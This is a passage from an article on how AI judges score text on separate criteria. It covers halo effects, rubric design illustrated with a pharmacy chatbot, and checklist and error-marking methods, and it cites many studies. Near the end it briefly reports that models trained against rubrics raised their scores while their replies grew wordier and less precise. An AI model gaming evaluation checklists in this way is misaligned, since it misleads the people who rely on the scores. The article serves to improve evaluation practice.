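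The halo effect was weaker in the other direction, with spelling mistakes lowering the faithfulness score by only 0.69. GPT-3.5 also missed some faults almost entirely, barely changing its informativeness score when a sentence was deleted or its coherence score when sentences were in the wrong order.

Hu and colleagues had 40 annotators check which aspects each change affected. The annotators compared damaged and undamaged versions of only four texts, one from each dataset, but covered all 18 changes. Their majority verdicts matched the team's expectations in 94.4% of cases when they had detailed definitions of the aspects, and in 76.8% when they had only the aspects' names.

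Detailed definitions made much less difference to GPT-3.5. Its scores dropped in a similar pattern whether the prompt contained a long definition, a short one or just the aspect's name, although its scores for different aspects were more alike when the prompt gave less detail. When the prompt gave no criterion, bad grammar and contradictions still lowered its scores sharply. The team concluded that the model has default ways of evaluating text that a definition doesn't override.

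Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The team also tried having it list the relevant errors before scoring, check its evaluation against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other aspects first, but none of these methods worked reliably. The prompt always included the source, even when the model was scoring fluency, and hiding it might have prevented much of the drop in the fluency score.

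GPT-4, which the team tested on a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall. When a negation reversed part of a text's meaning, GPT-4 lowered the overall score by 1.93 points and GPT-3.5 lowered it by 0.31. But GPT-4 was worse at leaving the other scores unchanged, particularly after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both.

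These models date from 2023, so the numbers don't apply to current judges. The texts were short, in English and mostly from GPT-4. The study's design is still useful because it tests whether each score changes with faults in its own aspect but not with faults in the others.

### High correlations between criteria

Correlation tests on somewhat newer judges have produced striking figures that are harder to interpret. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) used Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark on which an earlier study had found that style dominated overall verdicts. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. As in the earlier study, they gave a verdict on each of five criteria before the overall verdict and were told not to mix the criteria.

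The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. A model that ranked high for correctness nearly always ranked high for style too.

The study describes this as poor *discriminant validity*. A set of scores has discriminant validity if scores meant to measure different things really do differ. One way to check is to compare the correlations between two criteria with the correlations within each of them:

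ratio = (average correlation between criteria A and B) / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

Here the correlations are between scores on different questions. Suppose that models' correctness scores on two different questions correlate at 0.50 on average, and so do their style scores. If correctness on one question correlates with style on another at 0.45, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Style on one question then predicts correctness on another almost as well as correctness does. Feuer and colleagues used 0.85 as the upper limit for acceptable separation.

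A ratio or correlation can be high even if the judge kept the criteria apart. The figures come from comparing models, and one group of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers are presumably worse than GPT-4's on nearly every criterion, so even a perfect judge would score them lower on nearly every criterion.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a related statistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A common measure of internal consistency, which is high when texts that meet one item tend to meet the others, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The measure therefore reflected the answers much more than the judge. In simulations with the judge's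 error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

Zhu recommends calculating such statistics for the correct verdicts as well. The same comparison would help detect a halo effect. Suppose correctness and style correlate at 0.93 in the judge's scores. If they correlate at 0.90 in careful human scores for the same answers, the judge has added little to the correlation. If the human figure is 0.40, there is much more reason to suspect a halo effect.

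#### Verdicts that don't follow from the scores

The 2025 study also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores for the five criteria. It fitted this regression to each judge's verdicts on individual pairs of answers:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The *b* values are the weights that fit the verdicts best. The share of the variation in the verdicts that the five scores leave unexplained is 1 − R². A second version of the regression added squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. Even with this addition, much of the variation remained unexplained:

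| Judge | Unexplained variation in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret these figures as a failure to follow the rubric. That may be right, especially for DeepSeek, but the rubric also told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand. A regression with one set of weights for all questions can't capture that. Suppose a judge sensibly relies on correctness for medical questions and on style for poems:

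| Question | Correctness favors | Style favors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical 1 | A | B | A |
| Medical 2 | B | A | B |
| Poem 1 | A | B | B |
| Poem 2 | B | A | A |

The judge always follows its own scores. Yet across the four questions, the answer that wins on correctness wins overall only half the time, as does the answer that wins on style. If the preferences are equally strong, R² is 0, meaning that none of the variation is explained.

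Missing scores may also have added noise. In the study's first two set-ups, software couldn't extract a usable score from about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgments. GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments had no usable safety score in 33% of cases, often because the model wrote "N/A".

When the team turned GPT-4o mini's verdicts into a ranking of models, the same kind of regression explained 99.8% of the variation. The team takes this as a warning that a ranking can look precise while hiding inconsistent judgments. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels out much of the inconsistency, and a regression on five criteria can easily fit the results of about a dozen models. For the same reasons, a judge's criteria can look almost interchangeable across models even when its individual verdicts follow them only loosely.

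### More halo than in trained raters?

A more direct way to interpret a judge's halo is to compare it with that of trained people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with 12 judges and 2,377 student essays. The judges included several versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Of the essays, 977 were in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which markers score on five competencies. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained raters had scored each one.

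The study estimated halo as a residual correlation in a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. If a judge scores the same essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, that counts toward halo.

The first comparison suggested that the AI judges had more halo than people. Because the Portuguese essays had no separate scores from individual human raters, it compared the judges' figures for those essays with human figures for two sets of English essays. In a later check, the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the trained raters, and the result reversed:

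| | AI judges | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.15 to 0.49, average 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The people's figures rose sharply, although their scores had not changed, because the later calculation fitted people and AI judges together. With 11 judges and two people, the judges probably had the most influence on each essay's estimated quality. If a person rightly thought more of an essay than the judges did, that person's scores would be above the prediction on every trait, and the statistic would count this as halo.

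Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and asks for a new comparison on the same essays, with the analysis registered in advance. Sunkavalli also acknowledges that the extra check might not have been run if the first comparison had found no difference. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI judges have less halo than people. It shows that halo figures from different studies are comparable only if the texts, the criteria and the calculation match.

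The individual judges' figures are more informative, because all 12 scored the same Portuguese essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite matched the human total scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.50, but their halo figures were 0.15 and 0.49. Nova 2 Lite's separate scores therefore probably carried much less distinct information, which someone choosing a judge only by its agreement with human totals would have missed.

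These results may not apply to generated text. Students differ widely in spelling, grammar and argument, and those who are good at one are often good at the others. Texts from current language models usually have few language errors, so the judge's main task is to recognize false claims in well-written answers. Good writing and false claims probably occur together less often in student essays.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

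A judge that scores five aspects in one reply sees its earlier scores as it writes each new one. If it has just criticized an essay's grammar, that criticism may affect its next score. Scoring each aspect in a separate request prevents this, although the judge still sees the whole text each time.

Sunkavalli tested a separate call for each competency with the six cheapest judges. On the same essays, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this experiment after registering the original plan, so the result needs repeating. The experiment also doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate. Part of the reduction may come from chance, because a judge that happens to be generous in one call raises all the scores from that call, but not the scores from other calls.

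Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria separately changed the scores a great deal but left the ranking of models largely the same. This may seem to contradict Sunkavalli's result, but a halo can distort every score without changing which model comes first. Suppose that judging correctness and style together moves each score halfway toward the average of the two:

| | Correctness, separately | Style, separately | Correctness, together | Style, together |
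|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Model C | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.55 | 3.85 |

Model A beats model B on both correctness and style whether the judge scores them separately or together, although scoring them together halves the gap between each model's two scores. Model C is weaker than A on correctness but slightly better on style. C beats A on style by 4.0 to 3.8 when the judge scores style separately, but A wins by 4.0 to 3.85 when the judge scores both criteria together.

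Rankings are therefore most stable when models differ greatly in overall quality, as in the 2025 study. Separate scoring matters more when models are similar in overall quality but have different strengths, or when someone wants to know what is wrong with a particular text.

*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports the same kind of confusion, which it calls "criteria entanglement bias". Judges gave similar scores across criteria even when a text was objectively weaker on some of them. The effect was clearest with rubrics that ask for several scores on broad qualities, such as rubrics for creative writing. Scoring each criterion independently can reduce the problem, but it takes extra work.

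For some purposes, it makes little difference whether an AI judge scores criteria one at a time or all together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with cheaper classifiers on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. In the main runs, the language models judged one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects. In another run, they judged whole rubrics, and the study's main conclusions about accuracy and cost were the same.

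The same study gives a reason not to use one AI judge to check another. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For essays by learners of English, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. The human labels may also contain errors, but when two AI judges agree on a low fluency score, both may have reacted to something other than fluency.

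### Reacting to the right changes

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property that it claims to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this idea into two requirements. A judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the property, and it should change after an edit that does. They measure the two separately:

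invariance = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

Neither invariance nor sensitivity alone is enough to evaluate a judge. A judge that gives every text a 4 has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Averaging the two numbers would give both of these useless judges 0.5.

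An edit can be relevant to one aspect but not another. If someone rewrites the pharmacy chatbot's reply in a colder style without changing the advice, the empathy score should fall and the faithfulness score should stay the same. A damage test like the one by Hu and colleagues can therefore check both requirements for every aspect with the same set of altered texts. The 2024 experiment had already tested both, although Chen and colleagues write that, as far as they know, earlier work on judges had tested only invariance.

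Their own study covers a single property, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, and seven AI judges scored claims in four fields. The team used a cutoff to convert each judge's scores into verdicts and to compare the judges at similar levels of invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same after edits that should not change them. Invariance was 0.945, but sensitivity was only 0.319, so verdicts also stayed the same after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed them. The low sensitivity may partly come from the cutoff, since a score can fall without crossing it. The edits were also deliberately small.

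All seven judges were more sensitive to exaggerations of a claim's *scope* than of its *strength*, by 0.121 on average. Suppose a leaflet says that a medicine may cause drowsiness in adults. "It may cause drowsiness in adults and children" widens the scope, while "It causes drowsiness in adults" increases the strength. A judge of faithfulness may therefore overlook a missing "may" more often than an added group of patients.

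*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides software for both kinds of test. The software creates some edits that should reverse a judge's verdict and others, such as paraphrases or layout changes, that shouldn't affect it.

Researchers can also test a judge by changing the criterion instead of the text. Bagaria and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of HealthBench criteria. The judge should then have flipped its verdict on each reply. It did so for only 16.8% of replies from a Gemma model and 32.2% from a Llama model. Mistral-7B may have written some faulty reversals, although the team checked a number of them by hand. Still, the low figures suggest that the judge often relied on a general impression of the reply instead of the criterion, much as GPT-3.5 did when it had no criterion.

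### Damage tests on newer models

Newer damage tests are narrower than the one from 2024, but they show that some of the same problems persist. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), language models examined radiology reports that each contained one known type of error. In one version of the test, 60 reports had an error in the description of a finding. GPT-5.1 assigned 113 reports to that category and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned 96, so both must have misclassified many other errors. The models recognized errors of location, severity and negation more often than errors of terminology. A developer relying on these labels would know that there was an error but might try to fix the wrong problem.

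Judges also still have trouble with omissions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an experiment with software that writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Researchers removed facts from the notes and told AI judges to check for completeness, but the judges detected the missing facts hardly better than chance. They improved somewhat when they checked each fact in the conversation against the note. Their difficulty in detecting missing facts resembles GPT-3.5's failure to lower its informativeness score after a sentence was removed.

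Some aspects are harder for AI judges to score than others, even when the judges agree with people reasonably well overall. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that the summaries that were hard for people to score overlapped only partly with those that were hard for AI judges, after adjusting for summary quality and rater strictness. The mismatch was smaller for fluency and relevance than for other aspects. The paper suggests that consistency is harder for judges because they have to verify claims against the source. Good results for fluency therefore don't show that a judge can score faithfulness reliably.

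*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to write and edit replies to 105 health questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge them. Each question had one rubric from physicians and others from language models. GPT-5.6 Terra changed a reply as little as possible to make it fail every criterion in one rubric, and the judge then scored the edited reply with another rubric. Other edits were meant to make a reply pass every criterion.

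They measured the effect as the net number of criteria that changed divided by the number that could have changed. For example, if a reply meets six of the physicians' eight criteria, but only three after an edit aimed at a different rubric, the effect is 3 / 6, or 50%.

Edits that made a reply worse under one rubric tended to lower its score under the other substantially, while edits that improved it had little effect on the other score. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited replies to satisfy rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, the replies' scores on the physicians' rubrics didn't improve. The scores improved slightly when it used rubrics from Claude Opus 5 instead.

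The drops may not be a halo effect, because both rubrics concern the same question and partly require the same content. An edit that fails a whole rubric may therefore remove much of what a good answer needs. If a simple halo were the cause, improvements should also spread from one rubric to the other, and they mostly didn't. Skalnes and colleagues also define edits that target a single criterion. If people checked what each of these edits changed, the results could show more directly whether one fault lowers a current judge's unrelated scores.

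## Designing rubrics and scoring procedures that keep aspects apart

Raters can confuse aspects even when they have a good rubric. This happened with the crowdworkers in SummEval, who were given written definitions, and with GPT-3.5, even when its prompt defined the aspects at length. Evaluators can also decide what each rater sees, what to ignore and how to arrive at a score, and researchers have measured the effects of several of these choices.

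### The parts of a rubric

A complete rubric for one aspect contains:

- the name of the aspect
- a definition, because researchers use the same name for different things
- what to compare the text with, if anything
- what to ignore, especially faults that belong to other aspects
- the unit that raters judge, such as a claim, a sentence or a whole reply
- a scale with described levels
- borderline examples, with the right score for each

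*GIM* (2026), a benchmark in which AI judges check replies against lists of criteria, requires each criterion to be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and to test exactly one thing. "Is the reply kind and correct?" would not qualify because it tests two things.

Suppose a pharmacy customer writes that they forgot last night's tablet, feel stupid about it and don't know what to do. The leaflet tells patients to skip a missed tablet, take the next one at the usual time and never take two together. It doesn't mention whether missing a tablet is harmful. The chatbot replies:

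"Please don't feel stupid, almost everyone misses a tablet now and then. Skip the missed one and take your next tablet at the usual time. It won't do you any harm."

Three compact rubrics for this reply could look like this:

| | Faithfulness | Fluency | Empathic communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The leaflet supports everything the reply claims about the medicine | The sentences are grammatical, natural and easy to read | The wording acknowledges the customer's feelings and suits the situation |
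| Compare with | The leaflet | Nothing | The customer's message |
| Ignore | Tone, style, remarks that aren't about the medicine, and omissions that don't change the meaning | Whether the advice is correct or kind | Whether the advice is correct, and small language errors |
| Unit | Each claim | Each sentence; average the scores | The whole reply |
| Scale | Supported, unsupported or contradicted; the reply passes only if every claim is supported | 5: reads naturally; 3: clear but clumsy; 1: hard to understand | 5: responds to the feeling the customer described; 3: polite, but would suit any customer; 1: dismisses or blames the customer |
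| Borderline example | "It won't do you any harm" is unsupported, even if a pharmacist would agree | "No harm done." is not a full sentence but reads naturally, so it gets 5 | "Almost everyone misses a tablet" is reassuring after "don't feel stupid" (4), but can seem dismissive alone (2) |
| The rater sees | The reply, the message and the leaflet | Only the reply | The reply and the message |
| The rater doesn't see | Scores for the other aspects | The leaflet, the message and the other scores | The leaflet and the other scores |

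None of the raters should know whether a person or a program wrote the reply.

The reply scores 5 for fluency and at least 4 for empathy, but its last sentence makes it fail on faithfulness. That sentence may also have raised the empathy score, since it comforts the customer. Separate rubrics allow the same sentence to count against faithfulness and still count toward empathy.

The faithfulness rater still sees the reply's tone and may miss errors because of it. Crowdworkers in an earlier experiment missed more errors in confident texts. An evaluator could reduce this risk by giving the rater a plain list of claims, such as "Missing one tablet is harmless", instead of the reply, but someone would then have to check that the list is complete.

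### Criteria, definitions and levels

#### Removing the criteria

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), two AI judges scored replies to a wide range of tasks from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained criteria written for the task and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The researchers removed one or both and measured the correlation with human scores:

| The prompt contained | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
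|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria did more damage than removing the reference answer, and the weaker judge relied more on both. GPT-4o's scores were almost equally consistent across repeated judgments with the criteria (an alpha of 0.908) and without them (0.909), so a developer who checked only consistency would have missed the damage.

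Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, obtained a different result with Taiwanese exam questions. Six low-cost judges graded the same answers under three conditions. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

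The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many exam questions have a correct answer, so a judge can compare each reply with it. A judge checking faithfulness can similarly compare the text with its source. There is no official answer for comforting a worried customer, so criteria are likely to matter more for empathy. Lin's study had no human raters, so its reliability figures don't show whether the judges gave the right scores.

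#### More detail and more levels

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separated a judge's sensitivity to the wording of its prompt from its ability to tell texts apart. They made trivial changes to the prompts, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and had seven judges score the same texts with each version. They then fitted a statistical model of the kind that exam boards use to study test questions:

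P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the text's quality as estimated from the judge's scores. At quality b_k, the judge is as likely as not to give a score of at least k, and a larger *a* means that this probability rises more steeply with quality. Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects differences between texts:

reliability = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty)

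If the estimates have a variance of 0.8 and the average uncertainty is 0.2, reliability is 0.8.

Detailed definitions mostly made the judges less sensitive to wording, but they hardly improved reliability. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how natural chatbot replies were, the measure of variation between prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.12, while reliability went from 0.85 to 0.84.

The number of levels had more effect on reliability. These are averages over the seven judges:

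| | 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Some of the gain from three to five levels is expected, because a finer scale provides more information about each text. Higher reliability also doesn't mean a judge agrees with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that agreement between people and AI judges was highest on a scale from 0 to 5. On that scale, the AI judges' reliability depended heavily on the task. It was 0.969 for rating how similar two sentences are and 0.573 for SummEval's summaries, compared with 0.978 and 0.930 for human raters.

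Five or six levels are therefore a sensible default, and a rubric for an AI judge doesn't have to describe every level. Yamauchi and colleagues got about the same correlation with human scores when they described only levels 1 and 5 as when they described all five. Human raters may need more help, since raters in the 2007 translation competition made up their own rules for the middle of the scale.

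#### Clarifying disputed wording

When judges disagree, an evaluator might suspect that the rubric is unclear and rewrite the disputed parts. Han and Kim (2026) tested this approach in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split each rubric into small criteria, found the ones that caused the most disagreement and had Opus 5.5 rewrite them, adding examples where suitable ones existed.

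On SummEval, the new wording raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, from about 0.58. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the judges were responding to the clearer wording. But their agreement with the experts didn't improve (a change of −0.007, with a margin of error of about 0.03). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, the rewriting didn't clearly improve agreement among the judges or with the experts.

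The judges had settled on a shared reading of the rubric that was no closer to the experts' reading. The rewriting never used human scores, so it had no information about what the experts meant. Borderline examples that experts have scored could provide that information. Han and Kim cite earlier work in which representative examples and separate calls for each criterion tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

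### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

In one study of essay scoring, using a separate call for each criterion halved the halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the prompt.

Judges scored each criterion by itself and then scored all of them together. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of replies. The second figure is much lower mainly because each reply had up to ten criteria. If each verdict had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match only 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the mismatch, because the judges matched their own verdicts at least 98% of the time when they repeated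 the same task.

Longer lists of criteria shifted scores more. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 points with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts.

Scoring aspects together can also push their scores apart, rather than pull them closer as a halo effect would. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it scored them together.

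Separate scoring also isn't necessarily more accurate. The study compared verdicts on HealthBench with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger judge. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it scored criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it scored them together (77.3% against 72.9%). Related criteria may sometimes provide useful context. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so agreement with it is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

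One remedy is to train models to give the same verdicts when scoring a full list of criteria as when scoring each criterion alone. For Qwen3-8B, this training raised the share of scientific answers on which every score matched from 22% to 59%. However, it also preserves any mistakes the model makes when it scores criteria separately.

Cost is the main argument for scoring a whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read a whole rubric in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether the language models scored one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

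However, decision models can't produce explanations for their verdicts, and they make many of the same mistakes as language models. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Because of this overlap, sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model barely improved accuracy, though it saved money.

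For three aspects, as in the pharmacy's rubrics, separate calls are worth the modest extra cost. They also let the evaluator hide the leaflet from the fluency judge, which isn't possible with a joint prompt. For a checklist with dozens of items, one call per aspect is a reasonable compromise.

### Three alternatives to a direct score

An evaluator can ask a judge yes-or-no questions, have it mark errors, or train it for particular aspects, instead of asking it for a number.

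| Method | Input | Output | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | The text, one or more questions about an aspect, and any source needed to answer them | A probability of "yes", or the share of "yes" answers | Writing and testing the questions |
| Error marking | The text, its source and the definition of one aspect | The faulty words, with an explanation and a severity for each error, and often a score | Longer outputs and, in some methods, several large models |
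| Trained judges | The text and any source needed for the aspect | A score, sometimes with marked errors | Training data for each aspect; little computing power afterwards |

#### Yes-or-no questions

UniEval, which did well on fluency in the comparison of metrics described earlier, uses one question for each aspect. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, gave it questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

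score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

UniEval was trained without human scores, on good texts and versions of them damaged in one aspect at a time. Damaging fluency meant repeating, deleting or shuffling a few words. Damaging consistency meant changing numbers or names or replacing words with their opposites. Each aspect had 30,000 examples, half of them damaged.

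The same text can score very differently on different aspects. One summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane consisted of three well-formed but disconnected sentences. UniEval gave it 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence. The experts' scores, converted to the same scale, were 1.00 and 0.00.

On SummEval, UniEval's correlations with the experts' ratings ranged from 0.43 for relevance to 0.58 for coherence, while ROUGE-1's ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. UniEval takes little compute to run because it has fewer than a billion parameters, but to work at its best on a different kind of text or aspect, it needs new training data.

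Later methods use a large language model and replace the single question with a checklist. A checklist for empathy might include "Does the reply acknowledge the feeling that the customer described?" and "Does the reply avoid blaming the customer?" *Check-Eval* (Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo, 2024) reported higher correlations with human ratings than two earlier methods based on language models. Checklist methods vary. Of the ten ready-made ones in the *AutoChecklist* toolkit (2026), some use a reference answer to generate questions, and some give the questions different weights.

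Checklists don't always help. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and tested them with eight judges. When the judges had to choose the better of two replies, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts varied made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. It made no significant difference in any combination when the judges scored single replies. No single way of writing the checklists was best for all the judges.

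An evaluator who uses a checklist should report the answers for each aspect separately. If the checklist mixes questions about accuracy, style and kindness, the overall share of "yes" answers is just another overall score with hidden weights.

#### Marking errors

OpeNLGauge, the error-marking method described in the section on faithfulness, works for any aspect the evaluator can define. Its prompt requires each model to assess only that aspect and to justify every score below the maximum with at least one error. Removing these rules had mixed effects on individual models, but on average it lowered the group's correlation with human scores by up to 5.6 percentage points.

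Kartáč and colleagues had five experts check the errors that the method marked in 40 reports on basketball games. The experts accepted 83% of the marked passages as real errors, but fully accepted only 63% of the explanations. The check doesn't measure how many errors the method missed. The six models ran on two graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, which many research groups can afford. However, the method takes much more computing than getting a single score from one model.

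A judge's list of errors may also have little influence on its score. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) altered three judges' error lists and had the judges choose the scores again. When the researchers added a critical error covering the whole text, the score stayed the same for 29% to 81% of texts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these scores were already the lowest possible, but one judge also left more than 90% of its top scores for factual accuracy unchanged when the researchers made every error more severe.

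An evaluator can solve this problem by calculating the score from the list, just as the translation scores are calculated from error annotations. The list then fully explains the score. But Terentowicz and colleagues note that TIGERScore, an existing metric of this kind, matches human ratings less closely, so the more transparent score may be less accurate.

#### Judges trained for given aspects

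Zhong and colleagues also trained four versions of UniEval for one aspect each. Each row of this table shows how closely one version's scores correlated with the experts' scores for all four aspects:

| Trained for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Fluency | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
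| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| All four in turn | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The consistency and fluency versions matched the experts best on their own aspects. The relevance version, however, matched the experts' coherence scores better than their relevance scores, probably because its training data taught it to recognize almost the same fault as the coherence version. To damage coherence, the researchers replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and to damage relevance, they replaced several.

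A judge trained for one aspect therefore isolates that aspect only as well as its training examples do. The last row also shows that separate models aren't always better, since the single model trained on all four aspects did better on coherence and fluency.

Kartáč and colleagues trained a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 38,000 evaluations generated by their six larger models. Training took six hours on one graphics card. On news summaries, it raised the model's average correlation with human faithfulness labels from 0.25 to 0.64. The trained model was less reliable than the larger models at finding errors, since experts accepted only 72% of the passages it marked. A trained judge also reproduces the mistakes of the models that generated its training data, so an evaluator still has to check it against human judgments.

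### Cost, box-ticking and clues in the rubric

Detailed rubrics add some expense, but mostly they take more of people's time. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for nearly 130,000 judgments, about a fifth of a cent each, using current models at reduced batch prices. The slow part is the expert work of writing good criteria, scoring borderline examples and settling disputes. A team that only wants to choose the better of two very different systems may not need this work. It is easier to justify when the team will use the scores to repair a system or decide whether replies are safe.

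A more serious problem is that a reply can satisfy the checklist without being empathetic. "You feel stupid. Skip the tablet." gets a "yes" for naming the customer's feeling, but it would hurt many customers. Adding more questions may not help, because writers and models can learn to satisfy those too. The trained models' rubric scores rose while their replies became wordier and less precise. The pharmacy could regularly ask people which of two replies they would rather receive, without showing them the checklist. If they often prefer the reply with the lower empathy score, the checklist needs revision.

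A rubric's wording may also be enough to predict a judge's verdict without seeing the reply. Bagaria and colleagues trained a small classifier on the text of HealthBench criteria and an AI judge's verdicts. The classifier never saw the conversations or replies, yet it predicted verdicts on new criteria better than chance. The same was true of criteria for research questions.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most replies to a health question will be polite, and few will give the exact dose of a rare drug, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Bagaria and colleagues don't claim that the wording caused the verdicts. Their stronger evidence is that the verdict often stayed the same when they reversed the reply or the criterion, though the judge was a small, older model.

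An evaluator can check for the problem by giving the judge a reply to somebody else's question. The judge should give the reply the same fluency score, but shouldn't find that it responds to this customer's feelings or answers this customer's question. In Lin's study, the judges scored an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average, so they were clearly reacting to the answers.

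### Validating the procedure

An evaluator should test the whole procedure, including the rubric, the judge and the information the judge receives, before relying on its scores. The following steps would suit the pharmacy.

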